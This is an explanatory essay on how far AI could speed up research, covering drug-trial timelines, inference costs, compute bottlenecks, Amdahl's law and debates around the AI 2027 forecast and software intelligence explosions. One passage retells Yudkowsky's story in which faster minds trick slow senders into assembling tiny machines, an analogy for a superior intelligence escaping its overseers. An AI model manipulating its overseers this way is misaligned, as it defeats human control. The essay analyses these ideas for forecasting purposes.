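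Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would require a pace at least a hundred times today's, so he doubts the short deadline rather than the pace. He thinks each line of research needs some minimum number of rounds of experiments, each with its own delay, but that a very large number of lines could run at once. This is Gustafson's case, in which the amount of work grows and the time stays the same.

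Amodei's evidence mostly supports the value of better researchers, rather than faster or more numerous ones. If biologists overlooked CRISPR's use for 25 years, then better biologists would have helped, and enhanced humans could supply that as well as AI could. Speed and copies would increase the number of ideas that get followed up. His list of past successes also leaves out ideas that were obvious early but had to wait for an instrument, so it probably makes science look less dependent on waiting than it is. Others think he is too cautious. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

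### How much a better mind can learn from one observation

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that smarter minds would need far fewer observations. In the story, gene selection has raised the average human IQ to 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second. After about four million bits the flickering stops for ten years, then starts again, and people realize that each burst is a frame of video from another universe. They work out most of that universe's physics from three frames and predict the fifth almost exactly. Much later they trick the senders, who think very slowly, into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. From the first conversation on, the exchange takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

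Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. One bit of data can at best halve the remaining possibilities, but even within that limit, twenty perfectly chosen bits are enough to pick one theory out of a million.

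A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that real observations are rarely so well chosen. After the first few frames of an apple, further frames add almost no information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a slight breeze would hide that movement. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts before he could measure gravity between objects in a room. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made without any law of gravitation, so general relativity could not be deduced from them.

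A commenter objected that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a superintelligence, and that both predict the same falling apple. If so, a superintelligence might think of the right theory early, as Yudkowsky claims, and still need observations other than the apple's fall to confirm it.

Those observations may already exist, however. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein had proposed the test eight years earlier, but they argue that the delay held up little science, because his theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before. The history also supports them in a way they don't mention. Einstein's first prediction, in 1911, was half the correct value. An expedition to Crimea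 in 1914 might have caught the mistake, but war broke out. Einstein corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before any experiment had exposed the error.

Physics is well suited to deduction because a few equations cover an enormous range of events. Cells could have evolved in many ways, so the details of how they actually work have to be observed. A better mind would observe more efficiently and might save many rounds of experiments, but it could deduce much less about cells than about physics.

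### One drug, from discovery to approval

These waits add up in drug development. In the first stage, discovery, researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, screen thousands of compounds against it, improve the best ones and test them in animals. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim's overview, *How We Discover Our Innovative Medicines* (2023), puts this stage at four to five years.

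Trials in people follow, in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 47% of drugs passed Phase I between 2014 and 2023, 28% of those passed Phase II, and 55% of those passed Phase III. Regulators approved 92% of the drugs that passed Phase III, so 6.7% of drugs entering Phase I reached the market.

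The median time from first human trial to approval was 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020 (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*). A separate series from the health-data company IQVIA gives 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025 (reported in Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Recruiting patients takes a large part of this time. In 2025, the median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients (IQVIA, 2026, *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth*).

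| Stage | Typical time | Faster thinking | More copies | Better choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4–5 years, including animal studies | Shortens design and analysis | Widen the search if laboratories keep up | Fewer rounds |
| Animal studies | Months or more | No help | No help | Fewer repeats |
| Recruiting patients | Over 16 months per trial | Little help | Help to find patients and hospitals | A stronger drug needs fewer patients |
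| Treatment and follow-up | Depends on the disease | No help | No help | An earlier sign of benefit may do |
| Gaps between trials | Months or more | Shortens analysis and planning | Some help | Fewer changes of plan |
| Regulator's review | FDA target of 6 or 10 months | Helps if reviewers use it | Help if reviewers use them | A complete application avoids a second review |

In a rough calculation, a drug takes 14.5 years to develop, with 4.5 for discovery and 10 for the rest. Recruiting patients for three trials, at 16 months each, accounts for 4 of those 10 years, and the review takes about 10 months. That leaves a little over 5 years for treatment, follow-up, analysis and the gaps between trials. If thinking and planning take up 2 of those 5 years and half of discovery, unlimited AI speed would remove 4.25 years. The drug would then arrive in 10.25 years, a speedup of only 1.4. If copies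 also found patients ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 6.7 years, a speedup of 2.2.

So in this example AI would finish about twice as fast as enhanced humans of equal quality, even if it thought infinitely fast. The assumed shares are guesses, and the medians come from different sets of trials, but changing them moderately would not make AI ten times faster. AI might also lose its advantage in recruiting, which depends on how many suitable patients exist and agree to take part, because enhanced humans could pay more hospitals to look for patients.

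The two fastest of the 405 drugs in Brown and colleagues' data were osimertinib, for lung cancer, which took 984 days from first human trial to approval, and elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, which took 1,043. Elexacaftor was its maker's fourth approved drug for the disease, and each of the earlier ones had taken more than 2,000 days. Much of the usual decade is therefore not biologically necessary, but even these two drugs took over two and a half years.

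### Ways to shorten the wait

Doctors can sometimes replace the outcome they care about with an earlier sign of it, called a surrogate endpoint. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The FDA's accelerated approval programme allows a drug onto the market on such evidence, with confirmation to follow. Brown and colleagues found that accelerated drugs spent about three years less in clinical development, after allowing for other factors. Some of that difference may be because the drugs that qualify tend to work unusually well. Confirming the benefit also takes as long as before. Blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug, received accelerated approval in December 2014 and full approval only in July 2017.

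A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often came before sudden death. A large trial found that patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Researchers can tell whether a surrogate is reliable only if they have followed some patients to the final outcome. Copies could search old medical records for such cases, but for a new kind of treatment there may be none. Ageing is the hardest case, and Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of it may be what researchers need most. He notes that without them, people might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it.

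Simulation can save more time, because one validated simulation can replace many experiments. If validating it takes two years and each experiment takes six months, it saves time once it has replaced more than four experiments that would have run one after another. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that Amodei cites, replaced many experiments to determine the shapes of proteins, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nothing comparable exists for predicting how a whole patient responds to a drug.

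Developers can also overlap trial phases and begin manufacturing before they have results, as companies did for the Covid vaccines. Amodei says the vaccines took 9 months and thinks about 2 would have been enough. The pandemic also sped up the trials, because a vaccine trial can end only when enough participants have fallen ill. The final analysis of Pfizer and BioNTech's trial used 170 cases among more than 43,000 participants. Those cases would have taken far longer to appear with less virus circulating.

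Overlapping phases means starting a later phase before knowing whether the drug will pass the earlier ones, so the amount of waste depends on how often drugs pass. At Norstella's rates, only 13% of drugs pass both Phase I and Phase II. A company that started Phase III for every drug at the same time as Phase I would waste about seven of every eight Phase III trials, and would give thousands of patients drugs that had not passed basic safety tests. If companies could pick drugs that passed the first two phases 80% of the time, starting Phase III early would waste one trial in five, though patients in the wasted trials would still be in danger.

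Choosing fewer and better experiments would probably help most. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If patients enrol at a steady rate, recruitment would fall from 16 months to 4. Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they measure drugs that barely work. A team of AI systems or enhanced humans that only took strong drugs into trials would save years on each one.

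Yudkowsky and Soares add several general ways to spend less time waiting for experiments. Researchers can replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones run in parallel, or combine many tests into one experiment and spend more thought on untangling the results. They can also build for every likely answer and skip the test, as engineers did when they prepared a GPS satellite to run its clock with or without Einstein's correction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waiting would remain, and compare it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the hour of shopping takes as long as before.

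Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished in thirteen years instead of fifteen and cost $300 million less than its $3 billion budget. Improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the project's last two years. This is good evidence that able people find and remove bottlenecks. But the project still took 87% of its planned time, and reading DNA is unusually easy to divide among machines, unlike following a patient for five years.

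### What AI had sped up by 2026

Evidence so far suggests that AI has improved the early stages of drug development but done little for the later ones. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a comparison of drug programmes at small companies. Over the latest three years, programmes that used AI passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for similar programmes without it. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had reached Phase III to compare. Roland cautions that the AI group was small and that success rates across the industry had not changed.

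Most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. This may explain the pattern. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave predictably in the body, which Phase I tests, but Phase II depends on whether the target matters in the disease. If the 75% rate held everywhere and the later phases stayed at Norstella's rates, about 10.6% of drugs entering trials would reach the market, up from 6.7%. Companies would need about nine attempts per approved drug instead of fifteen. They would save a lot of money and need far fewer trial patients, but each successful drug would take as long as before.

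Drug development slowed in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer overall and that the gaps between them grew by three months. Faster thinking should help most with the gaps, since companies spend much of that time analysing results and planning. The longer gaps suggest that companies were not yet using AI for this work, or that funding and internal approvals were holding them up.

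Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and says it had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. In 2025 the company published a Phase II trial in *Nature Medicine* in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost about 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and it will take years to find out whether the drug keeps people alive longer.

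Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments chosen by software, can run more experiments per round and don't have to stop for nights and weekends between rounds. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, directing Ginkgo's robots, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein without living cells. The work took six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by about 40%. Few human teams could plan or pipette 6,000 mixtures a round, so copies and robots helped a great deal. But the task suited automation, because the reactions take hours and the robots can measure the result directly. If cells need five days to grow and staff need two more to prepare and read each batch, eliminating the staff time makes each round only 1.4 times as fast.

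## AI research on shared hardware

Experiments in AI research are mostly computations. A researcher trains a model, or changes one and tests it, and more chips usually bring the result sooner, so the waiting time w is less fixed than in a drug trial. But AI systems that do research would also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that help to build better AI systems, treats computing power as three separate bottlenecks: for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training the next model. A company with a fixed number of chips can give more to one of these only by taking chips from the others, and running each AI researcher faster uses more chips per token.

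### How one chip serves many users

Inference means running a trained model. The model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a pass through all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) works out what limits the speed, starting with a single chip. In each pass, the chip reads the parameters from memory once, however many users it serves, and does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each user. Providers therefore group many requests into a batch and generate one token for each request per pass.

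Nvidia's H100, the chip Erdil uses for most of his examples, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second. For a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, reading the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds. In that time, the chip can also do the arithmetic for about 300 users.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 206 |
| 300 | 206 | 62,000 |
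| 600 | 104 | 62,000 |

Adding users to a batch raises total output without slowing anyone, up to about 300 users. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so adding users slows everyone without raising total output. In this simple case, one batch size is best for both speed and total output. The two conflict once a model runs on several chips, because the chips have to exchange results for every user in the batch, and a smaller batch makes those exchanges shorter.

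### Why more chips stop helping

Splitting the parameters among chips shortens the reading, since each chip reads only its part. But the chips then hold partial results, which they must combine before the model can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges in each layer of an ordinary transformer. Even a tiny message takes about a microsecond to pass between two chips, and larger groups have to pass more of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, his simplified formula gives

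time per token = 0.64 ms × (√G − 1) + 42 ms / G

where G is the number of chips. One chip, if it had enough memory, would write 24 tokens a second. The best number is 26 chips, which write about 234. A hundred chips write only about 160, because they spend over nine tenths of their time passing messages. The same thing happened to the teams of agents in the earlier section, where coordination grew with team size until extra members slowed the work.

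On given hardware, one instance has a top speed that spending more money cannot raise. Erdil also finds that this top speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. To the extent that larger models think better, gaining speed can therefore mean accepting lower quality as well as running fewer copies.

### What speed costs

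Erdil's full model adds speculative decoding and the limits on how much data chips can exchange. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first it rejects. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts five at a time, the large model moves forward about 3.4 tokens per pass. At that acceptance rate, longer drafts cannot raise this above five. By guessing a chain of steps and checking them in parallel, the method can roughly double the speed at the same cost.

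The table gives Erdil's results for H100 chips using this method. The commercial speed is the one he expects providers to choose, based on the premium customers seemed willing to pay for faster tokens in 2024. The top speed is the maximum regardless of cost.

| Model | Commercial speed (tokens per second) | Users per batch | Top speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 136 | 189 |
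| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 58 | 122 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 61 | 213 | 106 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 247 | 215 |

The top speed is only about twice the commercial one, but reaching it takes about 170 times as much hardware per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, eight chips at the commercial setting produce about 440 tokens per second per chip. At top speed, 48 chips serve a single user and produce about 2.5 tokens per second per chip. A provider that ran slightly below top speed could keep a larger batch and spend much less.

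Specialised chips run models faster. The company Groq puts memory directly on its chips, so each can read up to 80 trillion bytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100. In 2024 its service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips, because faster reading does not shorten the time that messages between chips take. Each Groq chip also holds only about 230 million bytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs more than 300 of them. Chips and models have both changed since these measurements. Over the three Nvidia generations that Erdil compares, speed at a given cost rose by about 25% per generation, far more slowly than the price of computing fell.

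### Trading copies for speed

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research. It argues that if AI gives little help with even 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relied on this kind of trade in a comment replying to the critique. He said that a company whose AI researchers supply 900 times the labour of its human staff could run 30 times as many instances at 30 times the speed, instead of 900 times as many instances. The remaining 1% would then also go 30 times faster. He did not say what the company would give up to get the extra speed.

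Exchanging copies for speed helps a lot when a task contains chained work. If a task is 95% divisible and 5% chained, the formula from the first section gives a speedup of 19.6 for 900 copies at human speed and 367 for 30 copies at 30 times human speed. Even if the exchange lost three quarters of the labour, leaving the equivalent of seven or eight copies at 30 times human speed, the speedup would be 170. If the 5% is waiting time instead, the exchange gains nothing, and losing three quarters of the labour lowers the speedup from 19.6 to 18.4.

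Erdil's figures allow a rough estimate of how much labour is lost when AI runs faster. People speak at around 150 words a minute, a little over three tokens a second. If human thought runs at that pace and an AI system needs as many tokens as a person for the same thought, eight H100s running Llama 3.1 405B at its commercial speed amount to 58 instances at 18 times human speed, or about 1,060 people's worth of labour. Running the model as slowly as possible would get at most four times as many tokens from the same chips, because their arithmetic units are busy only about a quarter of the time at the commercial speed. So running at 18 times human speed loses up to three quarters of the labour the chips could supply. At 30 times human speed, or 100 tokens a second, the model is close to its maximum speed and the loss rises steeply. Greenblatt also expected AI researchers to run at 100 times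 human speed by the time they made progress a thousand times faster. That would be over 300 tokens a second, faster than any of the four models in the table can run on these chips.

The assumption that an AI system needs only one token for each human token may be far off. Eth and Davidson (2025) warn that the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Their report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, was published by the research group Forethought. Such a system would be slower than a person even at the fastest speed in the table, and extra copies could not make up for this on work where each step depends on the one before. *AI 2027*, however, defines speed by how soon an AI system finishes a task, not by how fast it writes. A system can finish sooner by making fewer mistakes, though it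 still has to wait while its code runs.

A company can run its instances at different speeds, with a few fast ones on the critical path and many slow, cheap ones on work that can be done in parallel. An agent that has just started a five-hour experiment doesn't benefit from generating tokens faster unless it has something else to think about.

Using more chips to run AI researchers faster leaves fewer for experiments. In *AI 2027*, the first superhuman coders use 5% of the company's computing power. If running them fast enough took four times as many chips per token, they would use 20%, leaving 80% for the rest of the company instead of 95%. That loss is bearable because the coders' initial share is small. It would matter far more if AI researchers already used half of the chips.

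### Training runs and fixed computing power

Training a model takes a long series of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the software adjusts the parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so the steps must run in order. More chips can process larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly reduces the number of steps. More chips can also make each step faster, until they spend most of their time exchanging results. Successive models form a longer sequence, because researchers use what they learn from one model to build the next.

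Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. They worry mainly about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software lets the same chips do more research, and progress accelerates. They treat fixed computing power and the length of training runs as the two main obstacles to such an explosion. They describe the longest training phase of the most capable models as several months of continuous work in large data centres.

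Eth and Davidson measure the returns to research by r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software doubles when it does the same work with half the computing or improves as much in some other way. If r is 1, every doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, and if r is 2, each takes about 30% less time. From past data on AI software, mostly on efficiency, they estimate that r is between 1 and 4.

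That estimate comes from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some methods work only at large scale, so part of the progress may have come from trying ideas at sizes that were previously out of reach. Eth and Davidson therefore lower r to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The size of the cut is a judgement, and the new range includes values above and below 1, so progress could either speed up or slow down. Even if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing much further.

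Several methods could ease the shortage of chips. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given quality. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could check designs for errors beforehand, watch every experiment and stop it once the answer was clear. They could also turn to research that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts or scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and divides up its tasks.

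Eth and Davidson propose using part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. They can use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If every later generation brought the same gain, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and so on, for a total of 90 days. Researchers would have to find each thirtyfold improvement in less time than the last, which is possible only if r stays well above 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They also note that run length is partly a choice, because when progress is fast a model goes out of date quickly and a company has more reason to train a somewhat weaker one in less time.

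### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies that have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times its former labour. The copies run on their own chips, and the computing power for experiments and training grows as it would have without them. The researchers estimated how much sooner one of their past projects would have finished, and how long the company would take to make the progress expected over the next few years or decades.

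| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2, 10 in 4–5, 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' progress in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3, 10 in 3–4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1, 10 in 1–2 |

Forethought summarizes these estimates as speedups of 2 to 20 times. Most of the five researchers said that the running time of experiments would be the main limit. One said that experiments already queue for computing power, so extra thinking would not speed up research enormously. The fourth expected the next three years of progress to come ten times faster but the next ten years of progress only about three times faster, perhaps because the copies would use up the easy improvements first. The first and fifth expected the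 speedup to grow over longer periods.

The researchers disagreed most about how much time better thinking could save on experiments. The first estimated that running experiments at smaller scale would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while the third estimated tenfold. The fifth estimated that better allocation of staff and chips would speed up the whole project by 5%, while the third estimated 10 to 100 times. One reason for the lower figures is that some methods fail at small scale but work at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not help GPT-2. On the other hand, small experiments mostly take coding time, so faster coding would greatly speed up all the informative ones.

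One researcher thought it might be hard to divide the work among many copies, which would have to review each other's code. Another thought AI employees might coordinate better than people, partly because they could all be copies of the same model. A third suggested that robotics, protein folding and fusion, which need data from the physical world, could use the extra thinking to get that data faster.

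The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, and Forethought says these people probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also assumes that the copies come with their own chips. In a real company, the copies would take chips from the experiments that limit the speedup, so the estimate of 2 to 20 is more likely too high than too low for AI no better than today's staff. AI systems better than the staff could do more with the same experiments.

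### Can labour replace computing power?

Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Above 1, labour can replace computing without limit. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on progress. In the form that Tom Davidson uses in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the pace of progress is

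pace = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, both set to 1 for today. The share α is the weight on computing power, which Davidson sets to one half. If ρ is negative and computing power stays fixed, even unlimited labour raises the pace to only α^(1/ρ) times today's. The table gives this ceiling and the pace with 900 times today's labour, the figure from Forethought's interviews.

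| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None |

The first row is Amdahl's law for a job that is half divisible. In that case thinking and computing take turns, and doing more of one never shortens the other. The rows below it assume that better thinking can save some computing, for instance by avoiding a pointless experiment. The interviewees' answers range from 2 to 20, which covers nearly the whole table, so they don't help much in choosing a row.

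The research organisation Epoch AI had argued that AI research might resemble American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ between labour and capital is 0.7. That gives a ρ of about −0.4, which Davidson translates into a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He thinks this ceiling is far too low, because economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have, which fast AI systems could do in days. There are also several ways to improve AI, and a company needs only one that takes little computing.

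He also finds the ceilings implausibly low. He cannot believe that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up today's progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is below thirtyfold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His argument depends on an intuition about the ceiling, though he formed it partly by asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking. The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight given to computing. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if α is 0.5, 3 if α is 0.8, and over 3,000 if α is 0.2. Nobody has measured α for AI research, so agreeing on ρ alone would do little to settle how high the ceiling is.

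Davidson gives an example, credited to Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI systems could in principle replace a neural network experiment by working through the network's arithmetic themselves. But the AI systems run on chips, and a language model uses vastly more arithmetic to multiply two numbers than a chip does, so on shared hardware this would take more computing than the experiment it replaced. The example is extreme, but all AI labour uses chips, and the formula leaves this out when L rises and K stays fixed.

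Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at AI companies from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. If companies use much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, computing and labour are good substitutes. The estimated σ was 2.58, which means that abundant AI labour could replace computing.

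Because testing an idea at close to the size of the largest AI model takes more computing as models grow, they then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments. The two estimates differ because the price of a unit of computing fell steeply while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which means they were buying more of something that had become cheaper under the first measure, but paying more for something they could not do without under the second.

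Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments each company can run is proportional to that ratio, so that number stays fixed for ten years in their data. They acknowledge that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed a lot, the second badly so. The first also assumes that research does not need more computing as the largest models grow, which is the point in dispute.

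In reply to the second version, Davidson argues that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and it has not. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence for a high σ, because the number of researchers grew greatly over the same years and may have hidden a moderate bottleneck. A record of how each company divided its chips between training and research would test both arguments.

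Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite limited compute, better software alone will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance of a milder result, in which AI makes more than three years of progress at the recent pace in under a year. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. Whether limited compute would prevent such rapid progress was still an open question in 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in AI research, but leaves bottlenecks in experiments and training to later work.

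If the middle row of the table is right, 900 times the labour makes AI about ten times as fast as a human staff of equal quality. Enhanced humans would narrow this gap a little, because they don't need chips to think and could use them all for experiments. Better choices of experiment and better execution would help either group. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. Greenblatt thinks that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing more than 100 times as useful. He extrapolates from his guess that the median employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much from computing as the best one.

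## How far serial limits cap automated research

Limited computing power would hold back automated AI research even if AI systems did every part of the work well. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman doubts that AI will soon do every part well, and he thinks the parts it does badly will limit how fast the rest can go.

### Two hundred activities

*AI 2027* describes four levels of AI. A superhuman coder does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research tasks. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best person, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power.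 They also estimated that AI would speed up the work by factors of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 at the four levels.

| Step | Human researchers alone | Speedup at the start of the step | Time at that speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

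These steps compress 117 years of human research into less than two years, and the forecast itself is faster still because the speedup grows during each step. Newman's case against it goes like this:

1. Building better AI takes many kinds of work. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, people collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety.
2. AI will speed up some of this work far less than the rest.
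3. A company cannot skip the slow work, or make up for it by doing more of the fast work.
4. The share of time that the slow work takes today therefore sets the largest possible speedup.
5. *AI 2027* needs speedups larger than that.

He gives an example with 200 activities, each of which takes at least 0.1% of the time. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and little help with the other 10. Those 10 take at least 1% of the time, so he limits the speedup to a hundredfold. If all 200 activities took equal time, those 10 would take 5%, and the limit would fall to 20-fold. If AI also did the middle 40 only five times faster, the limit would fall to 11-fold.

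A cap of 100 would hardly matter to the forecast, lengthening the last step in the table to 11 months and the whole path to about two and a half years. A cap of 20 would stretch the path to more than six years, and a cap of 10 would stretch it to twelve years. Newman's argument therefore depends on a slow remainder of at least several percent, and he offers no measurement of it. He does point out that Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains at speedups as small as two.

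A commenter asked whether Amdahl's law could work in the other direction, since human research has slow steps too and AI might be good at those. Newman replied that the law is not symmetric, because removing the steps people do worst can save a great deal of time, but the steps AI does worst still limit the overall speedup.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science in general. Speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole process only 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls the calculation simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep their present proportions, and much of the later argument concerns that assumption.

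### Greenblatt's mathematicians

In his comments on Newman's post, Greenblatt used pure mathematics as a test case because it needs almost no experiments. He considered emulating the 1,000 best mathematicians in software, making a billion copies of each and running them all 1,000 times faster than people. He expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster. None of the many activities in mathematics would stay slow, because the emulated mathematicians could already do them all or could learn to. The formula in the first section gives the same answer, because with no waiting time the speedup is at least k, however much of the thinking is chained.

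Greenblatt argued that a superhuman AI researcher leaves no slow human step, because by definition it can do the job of the best human researcher. Work that can't be divided among copies also goes faster, because a company can run fewer copies at higher speed. The remaining limit is the computing power that experiments need, which Greenblatt thought Newman should have argued about instead.

Newman answered that speed and copies add little where an AI does a task badly. If it chooses poorly which experiment to run next, many fast copies will choose poorly too. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible, but said such a system would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher. Newman's objection would then be about how soon such a researcher arrives.

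Newman accepted this. He had taken "AI researcher" to cover only what people with that job title do, whereas *AI 2027* used the term for everything that goes into making better AI. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each level, but said he might lengthen his estimates of the time needed to reach them.

The definition removes the slow steps after the milestone only by making the milestone harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a qualifying system would probably have to match the best experts at almost everything except vision. People would have to build it with less capable AI, and some human steps would still be slow. Greenblatt accepted that the point about varied activities applies to the superhuman coder, though he doubted it would change the result much. If coding takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of at most 2 from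 coding alone, well below the 5 that *AI 2027* assigns to the superhuman coder.

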